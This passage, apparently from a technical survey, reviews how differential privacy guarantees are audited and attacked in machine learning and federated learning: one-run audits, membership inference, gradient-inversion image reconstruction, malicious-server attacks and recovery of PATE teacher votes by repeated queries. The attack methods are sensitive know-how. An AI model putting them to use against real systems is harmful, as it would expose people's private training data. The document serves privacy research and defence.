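In 2023, Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski introduced an audit that gives a proven lower bound on epsilon from a single training run. The auditor flips a coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it, trains the model, and then guesses the coin flips. The auditor can skip canaries that are hard to judge. If epsilon is 1 and delta is zero, no attacker can expect to get more than 73% of these guesses right. An auditor who gets 73 out of 100 right would therefore estimate an epsilon of about 1, with a lower bound of about 0.6 at 95% confidence.

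Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, showed that this approach can miss even a complete failure of privacy. They illustrated the problem with three simple algorithms, none of which has a finite epsilon when delta is zero:

- An algorithm publishes one randomly chosen record. The auditor learns that record but has to guess blindly about nearly all the others.
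- An algorithm usually publishes nothing, but 1% of the time it publishes the entire dataset. A single run will probably miss the disaster, and the auditor's expected accuracy is only 50.5%.
- An algorithm takes a list of zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones is odd or even. Someone who knows every entry except one can work out the last. The auditor has randomised all the entries at once, so the answer does not help with any of them.

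The odd-or-even algorithm is an extreme case of interference, in which canaries hide one another. Interference also affects private training, because each update sums many gradients. Keinan and colleagues audited DP-SGD at an epsilon of 2, with an attacker who could insert any gradient and see every step. With one canary for each of the model's 1,000 parameters, the average lower bound on epsilon was 0.49. Using eight canaries per parameter raised it to 0.62, because the extra guesses outweighed the extra interference. In a simpler one-step test, the bound rose further when the auditor learned whether each guess was right before making the next.

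Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, treat each coin flip as a message sent through a noisy channel and reach a similar view of interference. They argue that auditors should always arrange canaries so that the canaries do not interfere with one another, and they give a tight method for audits with independent guesses.

The guesses are often not independent, since an auditor who releases only the most confident ones has compared them with one another. If an auditor makes an enormous number of guesses and releases only the one with the strongest evidence, that guess is likely to be right even if the algorithm is quite private, so it should count for less than a correct guess chosen at random. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by calculating how accurate the top guesses should be at each level of privacy. It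 also uses the whole trade-off curve instead of a single pair of epsilon and delta.

With enough canaries, the new method's lower bound came very close to the true epsilon for Gaussian noise, with and without random sampling. The 2023 method's bound did not come this close in any tested setting. The new method also gave higher lower bounds for DP-SGD.

This is consistent with the limits that Keinan and colleagues found. In the tests with near-perfect results, each secret coin flip had its own noisy output, so the canaries could not interfere with each other. Keinan and colleagues proved that single-run audits can be tight for algorithms that handle each record separately. When canaries do interfere, better statistics can extract more from the guesses but cannot recover the information lost to interference.

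### What a gap can mean

An audit figure can fall far below the formal epsilon for three reasons, which can overlap. The attack may be weak, the proof may be loose, or the attacker in the audit may have less information than the proof assumes. For PATE's votes, the exact calculation shows that a loose proof explains part of the gap. Researchers long suspected the same for DP-SGD, because attackers who saw only the finished model did much worse than the bound allows.

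Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, showed that weak attacks had caused much of that gap. Their attacker could not see the intermediate steps or insert artificial gradients, but could choose the model's starting weights. The privacy proof covers this choice because it holds for any starting weights.

They first trained the model without privacy on similar data, so it already handled ordinary images well and these produced small gradients during private training. The target, a blank image, still produced a large gradient, which made it stand out. The table shows the average epsilon they measured over five audits.

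| Formal epsilon | MNIST, random starting weights | MNIST, chosen starting weights | CIFAR-10, random starting weights | CIFAR-10, chosen starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

With only 1,000 training images and a formal epsilon of 10, the measured epsilon rose to 7.21 for MNIST and 6.95 for CIFAR-10. An attacker could realistically choose the starting weights, because many developers fine-tune a public model on private data, and whoever published that model set those weights.

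Each audit trained only 100 models with the target and 100 without, which is too few to prove a large epsilon directly. Annamalai and De Cristofaro instead assumed that the errors follow the trade-off curve for Gaussian noise and estimated its one parameter:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − false-positive rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-negative rate)

They then converted μ to epsilon. This conversion works because every training step used the whole dataset, and it would not apply directly to training with random sampling. They also chose the attack's decision threshold on the same models they used to measure its success, which is common but makes the results slightly less strict than true lower bounds. At small epsilons, 200 models were too few to detect much, so the near-zero figures in the top row are weak evidence of whether the proof is loose.

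*It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) shows that hiding the intermediate models may give a developer no extra privacy. Annamalai designed a loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) that makes the model record its own training. After each step, the function calculates how strongly that step suggests the target was in the data and adds this evidence to a running total. The total is stored in the higher digits of a parameter, where the noise cannot change it, leaving the lower digits free for the next noisy step. By the end, the final model contains as much evidence about the target as all the intermediate models together.

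Annamalai ran this algorithm 10,000 times at each setting, half with the target record and half without it. At formal epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 10, the audit of the final model matched the formal value to within the margin of error. Hiding the intermediate models therefore cannot give a stronger privacy guarantee that holds for every loss function.

A proof for ordinary neural networks might still be possible, because nobody would use Annamalai's loss to train a useful model. It rounds numbers, so its gradient jumps abruptly. Low final-model estimates in federated learning, such as 1.18 at a formal epsilon of 100, don't show whether ordinary training hides most of what happened in earlier rounds or whether a better attack would find it.

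### Why a low figure cannot replace the guarantee

An audit's lower bound rules out smaller values of epsilon but not larger ones. Even a perfectly executed audit can return 0.5 when the true epsilon is 0.5, 5 or 50. Its result depends on which attacks the auditor tried, whereas the formal guarantee covers every attack, including those nobody has invented. On CIFAR-10, changing only the starting weights raised the measured epsilon from 0.69 to 4.96 at the same formal guarantee, so a developer who had relied on the first figure would have greatly underestimated the risk.

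Audit results also cannot serve as a privacy budget, because lower bounds on epsilon do not combine into a valid bound on total privacy loss. Two models that each pass an audit might reveal much more together than either does alone.

Andrew and colleagues hope that researchers will try to break their estimates, the way cryptographers try to break hash functions that have no security proof. Years of failed attempts would give some reason to trust the estimates. Keinan and colleagues are more cautious and warn against using an audit as a "fig leaf" for an algorithm with a poor guarantee.

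Comparing an audit estimate with a formal epsilon can mislead. The noise-free Stack Overflow model had a final-model estimate of 4.60, lower than the formal epsilon of three of the four Gboard models listed earlier. But unlike the Gboard models, it has no proven limit on what an attacker can learn, and an attacker who saw every round could pick out its canaries almost perfectly.

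## What attacks recover from noised updates and models

Most real attackers can do less than an auditor. They get one finished model or one series of updates, plus whatever outside data they can find. In 2025 NIST ran a red-team exercise, in which outsiders play the attacker, to see how much such attackers could learn from federated models trained on genetic data.

### The NIST genomics exercise

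De Carvalho Bertoli (2026), who made the highest-scoring entry in the membership inference track, described the exercise from the attacker's side in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*. The models used 125,767 gene variants to predict which of four seed-coat colour categories a soybean plant belonged to. The organisers split the records into five parts, gave one part to each of four clients, and kept the fifth out of training.

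Each client trained a small neural network for 100 passes over its data, once without noise, once at an epsilon of 200 and once at an epsilon of 10, with delta set to one in 100,000. The clients added the noise during training with DP-SGD, so the server received models that already contained it. The privacy guarantee covered single records.

The attackers acted as a dishonest server that could query each client's model but could not see its parameters or gradients. One client colluded with the server and revealed which records it had used. For each of the other three, the attackers had between 59 and 95 candidate records, some of which the client had trained on, and a similar number that no client had used. They then had to identify which client, if any, had trained on each of 73 new records. Random assignment would get about 26% right.

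The winning attack combined seven simple classifiers with the model's loss on each record, which measures how badly the model predicts the correct label. A final classifier, trained on the colluding client's records, weighted these signals.

| Privacy level | Winning attack | Best comparison attack | Model accuracy in a separate simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 53.4% | 30.1% | about 93% |
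| Epsilon 200 | 38.4% | 28.8% | 80% to 85% |
| Epsilon 10 | 24.7% | 27.4% | 16% to 47% |

The accuracy figures come from de Carvalho Bertoli's own simulation of 50 rounds of federated training, with different amounts of local training in each round, not from the models that were attacked. Guessing the colour would be right about 25% of the time, so the models at an epsilon of 10 had learned little or nothing. The attack may have failed on them because they had little to leak.

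With only 73 records, the three attack scores represent 39, 28 and 18 correct answers. At an epsilon of 200, the winning attack got seven more records right than the next, a difference de Carvalho Bertoli found was not statistically significant. But guessing would get about 19 right, and 28 is roughly 2.4 standard deviations above that, so these models probably did leak. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because an epsilon of 200 allows almost any amount of leakage.

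The noise may not explain the whole fall from 53% to 38%, because the private models also used a different type of normalisation layer and a different optimiser.

A second test measured how many members the attack could identify with very few false alarms. It used 116 records whose membership status the colluding client had revealed, 13 of them members. At an epsilon of 200, the attack found four of the 13 with at most one false alarm, while a simpler attack based on the loss alone found none. Without noise, the simpler attack found more members, 12 compared with six. At an epsilon of 10, neither attack found any.

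These numbers are very uncertain, since four out of 13 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 61%. An attack that finds 10% of members would miss all 13 about a quarter of the time, so the zeros at an epsilon of 10 do not show that the models were safe. The test also targeted the one client whose true answers had trained the final classifier. As de Carvalho Bertoli describes the method, the seven classifiers feeding that classifier had already trained on 43 of the 116 records, which could inflate the result.

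The exercise shows that a fairly simple attack can find traces of training records in a model with a very large epsilon. It is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere, because with over 100,000 variables, few records and 100 passes over the data, the models were very likely to memorise, which helps an attacker.

### Reconstructing images from noisy gradients

Gradient inversion needs more access than the soybean attack because the attacker must see a client's update. Many tests of this attack add Gaussian noise without first clipping the gradient, so no amount of noise gives a finite epsilon.

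*Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. At each step, the attack also adjusts the image to bring its gradient closer to the observed noisy gradient. Although the generator was trained only on faces, the attack also recovered other kinds of pictures from gradients without noise.

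The table shows results for photographs of celebrities and a simple convolutional network. Image quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), where an increase of 10 dB means the average squared error falls tenfold. The last column gives the epsilon, at a delta of one in 100,000, that a single release would have if the client had clipped the gradient to a length of 1. These epsilon values do not come from the experiment.

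| Noise variance | Image quality | Typical error per pixel, as a share of the full range | Epsilon for one release, if clipped to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.1 dB | 1% | No limit |
| 0.0001 | 28.0 dB | 4% | 5,400 |
| 0.001 | 24.1 dB | 6% | 630 |
| 0.01 | 15.0 dB | 19% | 92 |
| 0.1 | 9.0 dB | 35% | 18 |

For comparison, a plain grey rectangle of a photograph's average shade would score 12 dB if the photograph's pixels typically differ from that average by a quarter of the full range. By that standard, the attack recovers a good likeness at the two lowest noise levels, something vague at 0.01, and nothing useful at 0.1. Even with clipping, the noise levels at which the attack works well would give epsilons in the hundreds or thousands for just one round of training.

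The results for noisy gradients are also a best case for the attacker. As the attack runs, image quality rises and then falls because the image starts to fit the noise. Meng and colleagues report the peak quality, which they found by comparing each intermediate image with the original. A real attacker does not have the original and would have to guess when to stop.

Each gradient also came from a single image. Without noise, reconstruction quality fell from 41.1 dB with one image per gradient to 24.5 dB with two and 12.1 dB with eight. The type of network mattered just as much. With a ResNet-18, quality was only 10.8 dB for a single image without noise. At a noise variance of 0.01, the new attack beat the best earlier one by about 1 dB, so it poses only a slightly greater threat.

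Repairing the recovered image afterwards does not overcome heavy noise either. *GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) trained a diffusion model to repair the blurred images that existing attacks produce. The attacker needs public images similar to the client's. They run the attack on those images and train the model to restore the originals from the blurred copies.

They measured success with DreamSim, a distance designed to match human judgements of similarity, where lower means more alike. With eight images per update and no noise, the repair reduced the distance from 0.60 to 0.45. With noise of standard deviation 0.0001, it reduced the distance from 0.73 to 0.61. At 0.001, it reduced the distance only from 0.87 to 0.84, because the original attack had recovered too little to repair. If the clients had clipped their updates to a length of 1, one release at that noise level would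 have an epsilon of about 500,000.

This noise had a standard deviation a tenth of the lowest level Meng and colleagues tested, yet it stopped the attack. The two experiments used different networks and different numbers of images, and unclipped gradients can have very different lengths. A noise level alone therefore gives little idea of how well it protects the images.

Some other ways of altering the gradient barely helped. In a face-recognition test, clients sent only the largest 5% of the numbers in each update. After Carletti and colleagues retrained the repair model for this defence, it reached a distance of 0.30, the same as when clients sent the full update.

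*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, November 2026) compares five attacks and measures how much the defences reduce accuracy. The experiments use a version of ResNet-18 that is especially easy to attack. The table gives results for CI-Net, the strongest of the five attacks when no noise is added. Its results are structural similarity scores, which are 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

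| Noise scale | CIFAR-10 similarity | CIFAR-10 model accuracy | Chest X-ray similarity | Chest X-ray model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 91.2% | 0.95 | 91.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.94 | 87.1% | 0.80 | 85.2% |
| 0.004 | 0.29 | 85.1% | 0.18 | 85.0% |

The paper's theory defines the noise scale as the noise multiplier. If the experiments use the same definition, a single update at a noise scale of 0.004 has an epsilon of about 32,000, which is far too large for a meaningful guarantee. The noise still stopped most of the reconstruction, but it lowered accuracy by about six percentage points. At the same noise scale, another attack, DGGI, reconstructed the X-rays somewhat better than CI-Net, with a similarity of 0.28.

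### Why membership can leak when reconstruction fails

An attacker testing for membership already has the record and wants to know whether the client trained on it. Suppose the client clips the record's gradient to a length of 1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each parameter. The attacker can compute the record's gradient and measure how far the noisy update extends in that direction. The noise in any single direction also has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the record shifts the measurement by ten standard deviations. If the attacker knows the rest of the update, they can tell with near certainty whether the record was used.

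Reconstruction is much harder than membership inference because the attacker has to recover thousands of unknown details. Changing one detail, such as the shape of an ear, might move the gradient by only 0.01, a tenth of the noise in that direction, so the update reveals almost nothing about the ear. Epsilon in this example is 92, which is too high to give useful protection against a well-informed membership attack, but the same noise may be enough to blur the reconstructed image.

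This does not guarantee protection against reconstruction. An attacker with a better image generator can fill in some details based on what pictures generally look like, and one who sees many updates from the same record can average out some of the noise. A password or short code also has far fewer details to recover than a photograph.

Ren and Zhang propose a defence that shows how much the two kinds of protection can differ. It adds noise only at right angles to the true gradient, scaled to the gradient's length, so the model still learns in the right direction. On chest X-rays, it reduced the similarity for CI-Net to 0.06 and kept accuracy at 89.3%. Both results were better than those for ordinary Gaussian noise at either level they tested.

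Under an assumption about the lengths of the gradients, they also claim that this defence has the same differential privacy budget as DP-SGD. That cannot be right. Let g be the true gradient and g′ the noisy one that the client sends. Because the noise is at right angles to g,

g′ · g = ‖g‖²

exactly, every time. Suppose an attacker knows every record in the update except one and has two candidates for the last. The attacker can calculate g for each candidate and check which one satisfies the equation. The wrong one has essentially no chance of doing so. The defence blurs the images in these tests, but it has no finite epsilon and gives this attacker a perfect membership test.

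### When clients add noise to their data

Clients can also add noise before they calculate a gradient. *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which each client randomly changes the numbers that describe its images, mostly by flipping bits, and trains on the result. This is a form of local noise, and by the post-processing rule a dishonest server cannot weaken the guarantee by tampering with the model.

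The server can still extract all the information that the guarantee allows to leak. It starts with a target record and alters the model it sends out so that one number in the returned gradient shows whether the client's data included anything very close to that record. This test is always right without noise, but noise can make it fail by changing the target too much to recognise or by making another record look like the target.

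Let P be the probability that the noise moves a record out of its own small neighbourhood, n the number of records the client holds, and m the number of possible noisy records. Starting from even odds, the attack is right with probability at least

1 − (P/2) · (n + m − 1)/(m − 1)

When the noisy record has many bits, m is very large and the last fraction is close to 1. If P is 20%, the attack is then right at least 90% of the time. To stop the attack, the noise has to turn most records into different ones, which also makes them much less useful for training.

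This formula gives a proven minimum success rate for a particular attack, whereas an audit gives an estimate. Nguyen and colleagues also prove the same upper limit on every attack's success rate as Humphries and colleagues do. Keeping that limit below 80% requires an epsilon of less than about 1.4.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the attack was right almost 100% of the time as epsilon approached 6. With one of the four noise methods, BitRand, keeping the attack's success rate below 80% on CIFAR-10 reduced the model's accuracy by at least 20%. The other three methods kept the model more accurate at low epsilons, but the attack succeeded against them almost every time at epsilons of 5 to 6.

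A second attack, on vision transformers, was nearly always right when epsilon was 3 or higher, although the formal limit on its accuracy at an epsilon of 3 is about 95%. These models divide an image into patches, and the clients added noise to the description of each patch. If the stated epsilon covers only a single patch, the epsilon for a whole image is much larger, which would explain why the attack exceeded the limit.

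These figures apply to noise on the data and do not carry over directly to Gaussian noise on updates. But they show that a dishonest server can come close to the formal limit at epsilons that developers often call reasonable.

### Central and local noise against the same attacks

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2022) tested two ways of adding noise. In the local version, clients ran DP-SGD on their own records. At an epsilon of 8.6, this reduced a dishonest server's success rate from 91% to 53%, where guessing gets 50%. In the central version, the server added the noise to hide each client's whole dataset.

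The server isolated a client from the others and pushed the shared model to do badly on a target record. If the client had trained on that record, its next update would quickly correct the error. Another client could try a weaker version of this attack through the shared model. The table shows the success rates of these active attacks with four clients.

| Dataset | Protection | Server's attack | Another client's attack | Model accuracy |
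|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | None | 91% | 75% | 82% |
| CIFAR-100 | Local, epsilon 8.6 | 53% | 55% | 68% |
| CIFAR-100 | Central, epsilon 5.8 | Server trusted | 52% | 69% |
| Purchase100 (shopping records) | None | 82% | 68% | 84% |
| Purchase100 | Local, epsilon 8.6 | 62% | 54% | 65% |
| Purchase100 | Central, epsilon 5.8 | Server trusted | 55% | 70% |
| Texas100 (hospital records) | None | 71% | 66% | 56% |
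| Texas100 | Local, epsilon 8.6 | 59% | 58% | 48% |
| Texas100 | Central, epsilon 5.8 | Server trusted | 52% | 45% |

An epsilon of 8.6 allows an attacker to be right more than 99.9% of the time, so the guarantee alone does not explain these low success rates. The later attack by Nguyen and colleagues succeeded almost every time at a smaller epsilon, but it faced a different kind of noise. In the 2022 results, local noise stopped one attack that was strong for its time, but it also lowered the model's accuracy by 8 to 19 percentage points.

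For their central results on CIFAR-100, Naseri and colleagues list a noise multiplier of 0.8. If all four clients take part, a single round then has an epsilon of about 5.7, almost as much as they report for the whole run. By the formula z√d/n, the noise in a model with a million parameters would also be 200 times as long as the largest possible average update. A model trained with that much noise should not reach the reported 69% accuracy. Either the experiment added less noise than the guarantee requires, or the stated epsilon does not cover a client's whole dataset.

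They also tested central noise with no useful privacy budget, clipping updates to a length of 15 and adding noise with a standard deviation of only 0.006. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the other client's success only from 75% to 71%, while accuracy fell from 82% to 76%.

The study also tested property inference, in which the attacker looks for a pattern in a client's data rather than for one record. The clients trained a model to recognise gender in photographs, and the attacker tried to infer the race of the people in another client's photographs. Attacks were scored by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for a perfect attack and 0.5 for guessing. With ten clients, the AUC was 0.87 without noise, 0.86 with local noise at an epsilon of 10.7, and 0.85 with central noise at an epsilon of 8.1. Lowering the central epsilon to 4.7 cut the model's accuracy to 57%.

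Record-level noise is not designed to hide a pattern shared by many records. Adding clients weakened the attack far more than either kind of noise did. With 30 clients, the attack did no better than guessing, even without protection.

Newer membership attacks track the model over many rounds instead of one update or the final model. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on CIFAR-100 with ten clients. The attackers followed the training rules and only watched. Without a defence, the attacks averaged an AUC of 0.77.

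When two of the clients used DP-SGD, the AUC of six of the seven attacks against them fell to between 0.50 and 0.54. The AUC of the seventh, SeqMIA, fell only from 0.89 to 0.81. A defender who tested only the other six would have thought these clients were well protected. Simply adding noise to the updates did not help, and the average AUC was 0.79.

The shared model lost only about one percentage point of accuracy with DP-SGD, but eight of the ten clients were training without it. Bai and colleagues found that when only some clients use a defence, the model responds differently to their records than to other clients' records. An attacker can use this difference to tell which client a record came from, even if the record no longer stands out from data that nobody trained on.

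### Results side by side

The table lists the main results. The studies use different data, attackers and measures of success, so their results can't be used to rank the defences. Figures in brackets are for the same test without noise.

| Study | Where the noise goes | Epsilon or noise level | Attacker | Result | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Carvalho Bertoli | Each client's training | Epsilon 200 | Server that can query the models, helped by one client | 38% of records placed correctly (53%); guessing gets 26% | 80% to 85% (93%), in a separate simulation |
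| de Carvalho Bertoli | Each client's training | Epsilon 10 | Same | 25% placed correctly (53%) | 16% to 47% (93%), in a separate simulation |
| Meng and colleagues | Unclipped gradient of one image | Variance 0.01, no finite epsilon | Anyone who sees the gradient | Image quality 15 dB (41 dB) | – |
| Carletti and colleagues | Gradient of eight images | Standard deviation 0.001 | Server with similar public images | DreamSim distance 0.84 (0.45) | – |
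| Ren and Zhang | Client's gradient, CIFAR-10 | Noise scale 0.004 | Anyone who sees the gradient | Similarity 0.29 (0.99) | 85.1% (91.2%) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Client's data, by flipping bits | Epsilon near 6 | Server that alters the model | Nearly 100% correct on membership | At least 20% lost to keep the attack below 80% (BitRand) |
| Naseri and colleagues | Each client's training, CIFAR-100 | Epsilon 8.6 | Server that alters the model | 53% correct on membership (91%) | 68% (82%) |
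| Naseri and colleagues | Server's average, CIFAR-100 | Epsilon 5.8, doubtful | Another client | 52% correct on membership (75%) | 69% (82%) |
| Naseri and colleagues | Server's average, photographs of faces | Epsilon 8.1 | Another client | AUC 0.85 for a property of the data (0.87) | 83% (89%) |
| Bai and colleagues | Training of two out of ten clients | DP-SGD, one setting | Server or client that watches every round | AUC 0.81 for the strongest attack (0.89) | About 45% (46%) |

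## What stays exposed even when the guarantee holds

PATE's guarantee covers the people whose records trained the teachers, but not the people whose records the teachers label. In 2022, Wang and colleagues showed that someone who can send the same input to a PATE service many times can work out roughly how the teachers voted on it. Those votes can reveal something about the person the input describes, even though the guarantee still holds.

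### Recovering the teachers' votes

PATE draws fresh noise for every answer, so the same question can get different answers. The attack uses this in three steps:

1. The attacker sends one input repeatedly and counts how often each label comes back.
2. For any vote histogram, a formula gives the chance of each label winning. The attacker searches for the histogram whose predicted chances best match the observed frequencies.
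3. Only the differences between counts affect the answers, so the attacker adds the same number to every count until the total equals the number of teachers.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 15 vote histograms from MNIST and 15 from SVHN, with 250 teachers and noise with a standard deviation of 40 votes. The attacker stopped at the standard privacy budgets, an epsilon of 1.97 for MNIST and 4.96 for SVHN. On average, the attacker assigned 11% of the votes to the wrong label on MNIST and 5% on SVHN. The errors would have been about 28% and 11% if the attacker had assumed that every teacher chose the winning label, so the attack recovered much more than the winning label.

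More noise often made the attack more accurate. Without noise, PATE would return the same label every time, so the attacker would learn nothing after the first answer. In the MNIST vote described earlier, 214 of 250 teachers agreed. With a noise level of 40 votes, only about nine of 10,000 answers would give a different label, too few for the attacker to estimate how the other 36 teachers voted. With a noise level of 100, about 3,000 answers would differ, and the attacker could estimate those votes much more accurately from how often each label appeared.

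In tests with 10,000 questions and noise levels from 40 to 100, the error was often as low as 0.03. It rose again at a noise level of 400, because that much noise makes every label almost equally likely to win. The correlation between the attack's epsilon and its error was only −0.20, according to Wang's 2024 thesis on the same attack, so epsilon was a poor guide to how much of the vote leaked.

### What a split vote can reveal

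To show why votes can be sensitive, Wang and colleagues trained 250 teachers on a census table of about 41,000 people to predict who earned more than $50,000. About 1% of the people had a PhD. The researchers removed the education columns, so neither the teachers nor the attacker could see who had one.

Each teacher's training data included only about one PhD holder, so the teachers were more likely to disagree about people with PhDs. The attacker guessed that someone had a PhD whenever fewer than 75% of the teachers agreed. On a test set with equal numbers of PhD holders and other people, 75% of these guesses were right.

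That figure depends heavily on the balanced test set, in which half the people have PhDs. A guess that is right 75% of the time there triples the odds that someone has a PhD. If only 1% of people have one, about 3% of the people the attacker flags would have one. The attack therefore gives weak evidence about any one person, although Wang and colleagues expect better results from attackers who look for more distinctive voting patterns.

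They also tried the whole attack on 20 people, first recovering the votes at an epsilon of 1.9. The results were similar, but 20 people are too few to measure the attack's accuracy well.

### Stopping repeated questions

Wang and colleagues agree that the attack does not violate differential privacy, but they object that people expect a private system to also protect the person it classifies.

Releasing only a student model prevents the attack, because outsiders then can't query the teachers for more noisy votes. The risk remains for services that keep answering queries with their teachers, and for CaPC, in which institutions query one another's models.

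Such a service could store its first answer to each question and return it whenever that question is repeated. But an attacker could alter the input slightly so that it counts as a new question but gets nearly the same votes. Wang's thesis suggests grouping similar inputs and limiting the number of questions for each group. An attacker might then find inputs that look very different but that the models treat alike. Wang did not test these defences.

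Storing answers is also impossible when questions are confidential, as in CaPC. A limit on the total number of questions would have to be very strict to stop the attack, which needs no more questions than a developer might send to train a student.

### Facts about people who never took part

A private model can reveal something about you by being accurate. The 2018 PATE student model trained on the Adult census table was 83.7% accurate at predicting whether people earned more than $50,000, while always guessing the lower income would be right about three-quarters of the time. Anyone who knows your age, job and working hours could use such a model to guess your income, whether or not your record was in the training data.

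*On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models* (Tran and Fioretto, 2023) gives the example of a model that uses a defendant's demographics, education and crime to predict whether they will reoffend. A court could use the prediction against someone whose data the developer never had. Reducing epsilon would help that person only by making the model less accurate.

A guarantee for single records also does not stop an attacker from learning facts about a whole institution, such as the share of a hospital's patients with HIV. In the property inference tests described earlier, record-level noise barely hid such patterns. Protecting each hospital's entire dataset would limit what the model reveals about any one hospital, but not about patients in general.

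### Relatives and contacts

Suppose Ann stays out of a genetic study but her brother joins. If the results show that he inherited a rare disease variant from one of their parents, Ann has about a 50% chance of carrying it too.

Her brother's guarantee gives Ann some protection. If he is her only relative in the study, the results depend on her genes only through his record. With delta at zero and a guarantee that covers replacing one record, the results can multiply the odds that she carries the variant by at most e^ε. If five of her relatives join, which she has no say in, the limit becomes e^(5ε). At an epsilon of 1, that is an increase from 2.7 to 148. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) notes that protection for groups weakens exponentially as the group grows.

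The same thing can happen with text. Suppose five family members all type their home address on their phones. Google's first Spanish keyboard model had a μ of about 1.27 for each phone, which limits an attacker who starts from even odds to guessing correctly about one phone's data about 74% of the time. For the five phones together, μ can be five times as large, which raises the limit to more than 99.9%. A real attacker may be much less accurate, but the guarantee no longer rules out near-certainty about the address.

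Humphries and colleagues, who proved the limit on membership inference described earlier, also found in tests that attacks can work much better when training records depend on one another. Experiments that choose records independently can therefore underestimate the risk to families and other connected groups.

### One person, many records

The guarantee also weakens when one person has several records and the adjacency relation covers only one of them. Suppose a patient has ten scans in a dataset and μ is 0.5 for each scan. An attacker starting from even odds can be right at most 60% of the time about whether a particular scan was used. If the attacker is instead guessing whether all ten scans were used or none were, μ can reach 5, and the limit rises to about 99%.

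PATE can avoid this by keeping all of a person's records in one slice, which is how Rinberg and colleagues describe the method. If a developer divides the data by scan instead, the patient's ten scans could go to ten teachers and change ten votes. The published epsilon would be the same either way, but when the data is divided by scan, it would not cover the whole patient.

In federated learning, a guarantee may cover only single records, not everything a client holds. *PAC-DP* (2026), which is unrelated to the PAC privacy described earlier, chooses a clip limit for each client and round. Its guarantee covers single records because each client clips the gradient from every example separately. That suits a hospital with one record per patient. On a phone, it would protect each message separately, but dozens of messages to the same clinic could together reveal an illness that no single message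 mentions.

A developer can fix this by grouping records by person before training and accounting for the whole group. This requires knowing which records belong to the same person, which can be difficult when a patient has visited several hospitals under different identification numbers.

### When the public data is sensitive

PATE's epsilon does not cover the public inputs that train the student. Suppose a hospital collects its public skin photographs from a patient support forum. The people who posted them may have wanted advice from other patients, with no idea that their pictures would train a model. The student trains on the photographs directly and could memorise a recognisable tattoo or face.

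An image can be at risk even if the teachers never label it, because the student may also learn from unlabelled images. If a patient's photograph is in both the hospital's private records and the forum collection, the noisy vote protects only the private copy.

The same applies to federated models that are first trained on public text, as Google's US English keyboard model was. Web pages can contain personal details that someone else posted, and the privacy budget covers only the later training on phones.

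A developer with only sensitive inputs could train the student with DP-SGD, which would give those inputs their own privacy guarantee, or generate artificial inputs, as TabPATE does. Either option is likely to reduce accuracy.

### Why PATE can fail rare groups

Even when everyone has the same epsilon, differential privacy can reduce accuracy more for some people than for others. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 barely affects a count of 10,000 but can change a count of 20 by half. Near and Darais warned in a presentation of their draft guidelines that differential privacy "can create or amplify systemic bias."

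In PATE, the people most at risk are those on whom the teachers disagree. Suppose 150 teachers choose between two labels, and the noise added to each label's count has a standard deviation of 50 votes. The noise changes the winner about 1.7% of the time when the teachers are unanimous and about 44% of the time when they split 80 to 70.

Tran and Fioretto proved a limit on how far this noise can move the student from the model it would have been without it. To calculate the limit, they multiply the chance that each public input's label changes by that input's influence on the student, then add the results. A large group can therefore suffer too, if its members are hard to classify or have unusually large values in their records. The proof covers only models whose loss has a simple bowl shape, but experiments with neural networks on four tabular datasets and one of face photographs showed the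 same pattern.

Confident-GNMax avoids many wrong labels by discarding questions on which the teachers disagree, but this can leave the student with few examples from rare groups. With the 5,000-teacher settings described earlier, if a group's top label typically gets half the votes, the student would receive labels for that group's questions less than a third as often as for a group on which the teachers are unanimous. Tran and Fioretto warn that this kind of selection could create its own unfairness, but they did not test this.

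*Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier* (2023) introduces FairPATE, which also rejects questions if answering them would make a label's rate differ too much between groups. This adds no privacy loss. However, equal rates do not ensure equal accuracy, and rejecting questions can change the mix of labels that the student learns from.

Tran and Fioretto propose giving the student each label's noisy share of the votes instead of only the winning label. If 76 teachers choose one label and 74 the other, the student learns that the vote was close, even if noise changes which label wins. The change narrowed the gap between groups with no apparent loss of accuracy.

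They state that the privacy loss is the same as in ordinary PATE. That is true of the worst-case bound, but not of the lower data-dependent bound, which relies on publishing only the winner. If vote shares were published instead, the 2018 MNIST student would have an epsilon of about 3 rather than 1.97. Whoever trains the student would also receive noisy versions of the votes that Wang and colleagues had to reconstruct.

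### How clipping affects rare groups

In DP-SGD and federated learning, clipping can also disadvantage rare groups. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) explains that minority groups often produce larger gradients, so clipping shrinks their gradients more and pulls the average towards the majority. The same thing happened to one of the three users in the earlier clipping example.

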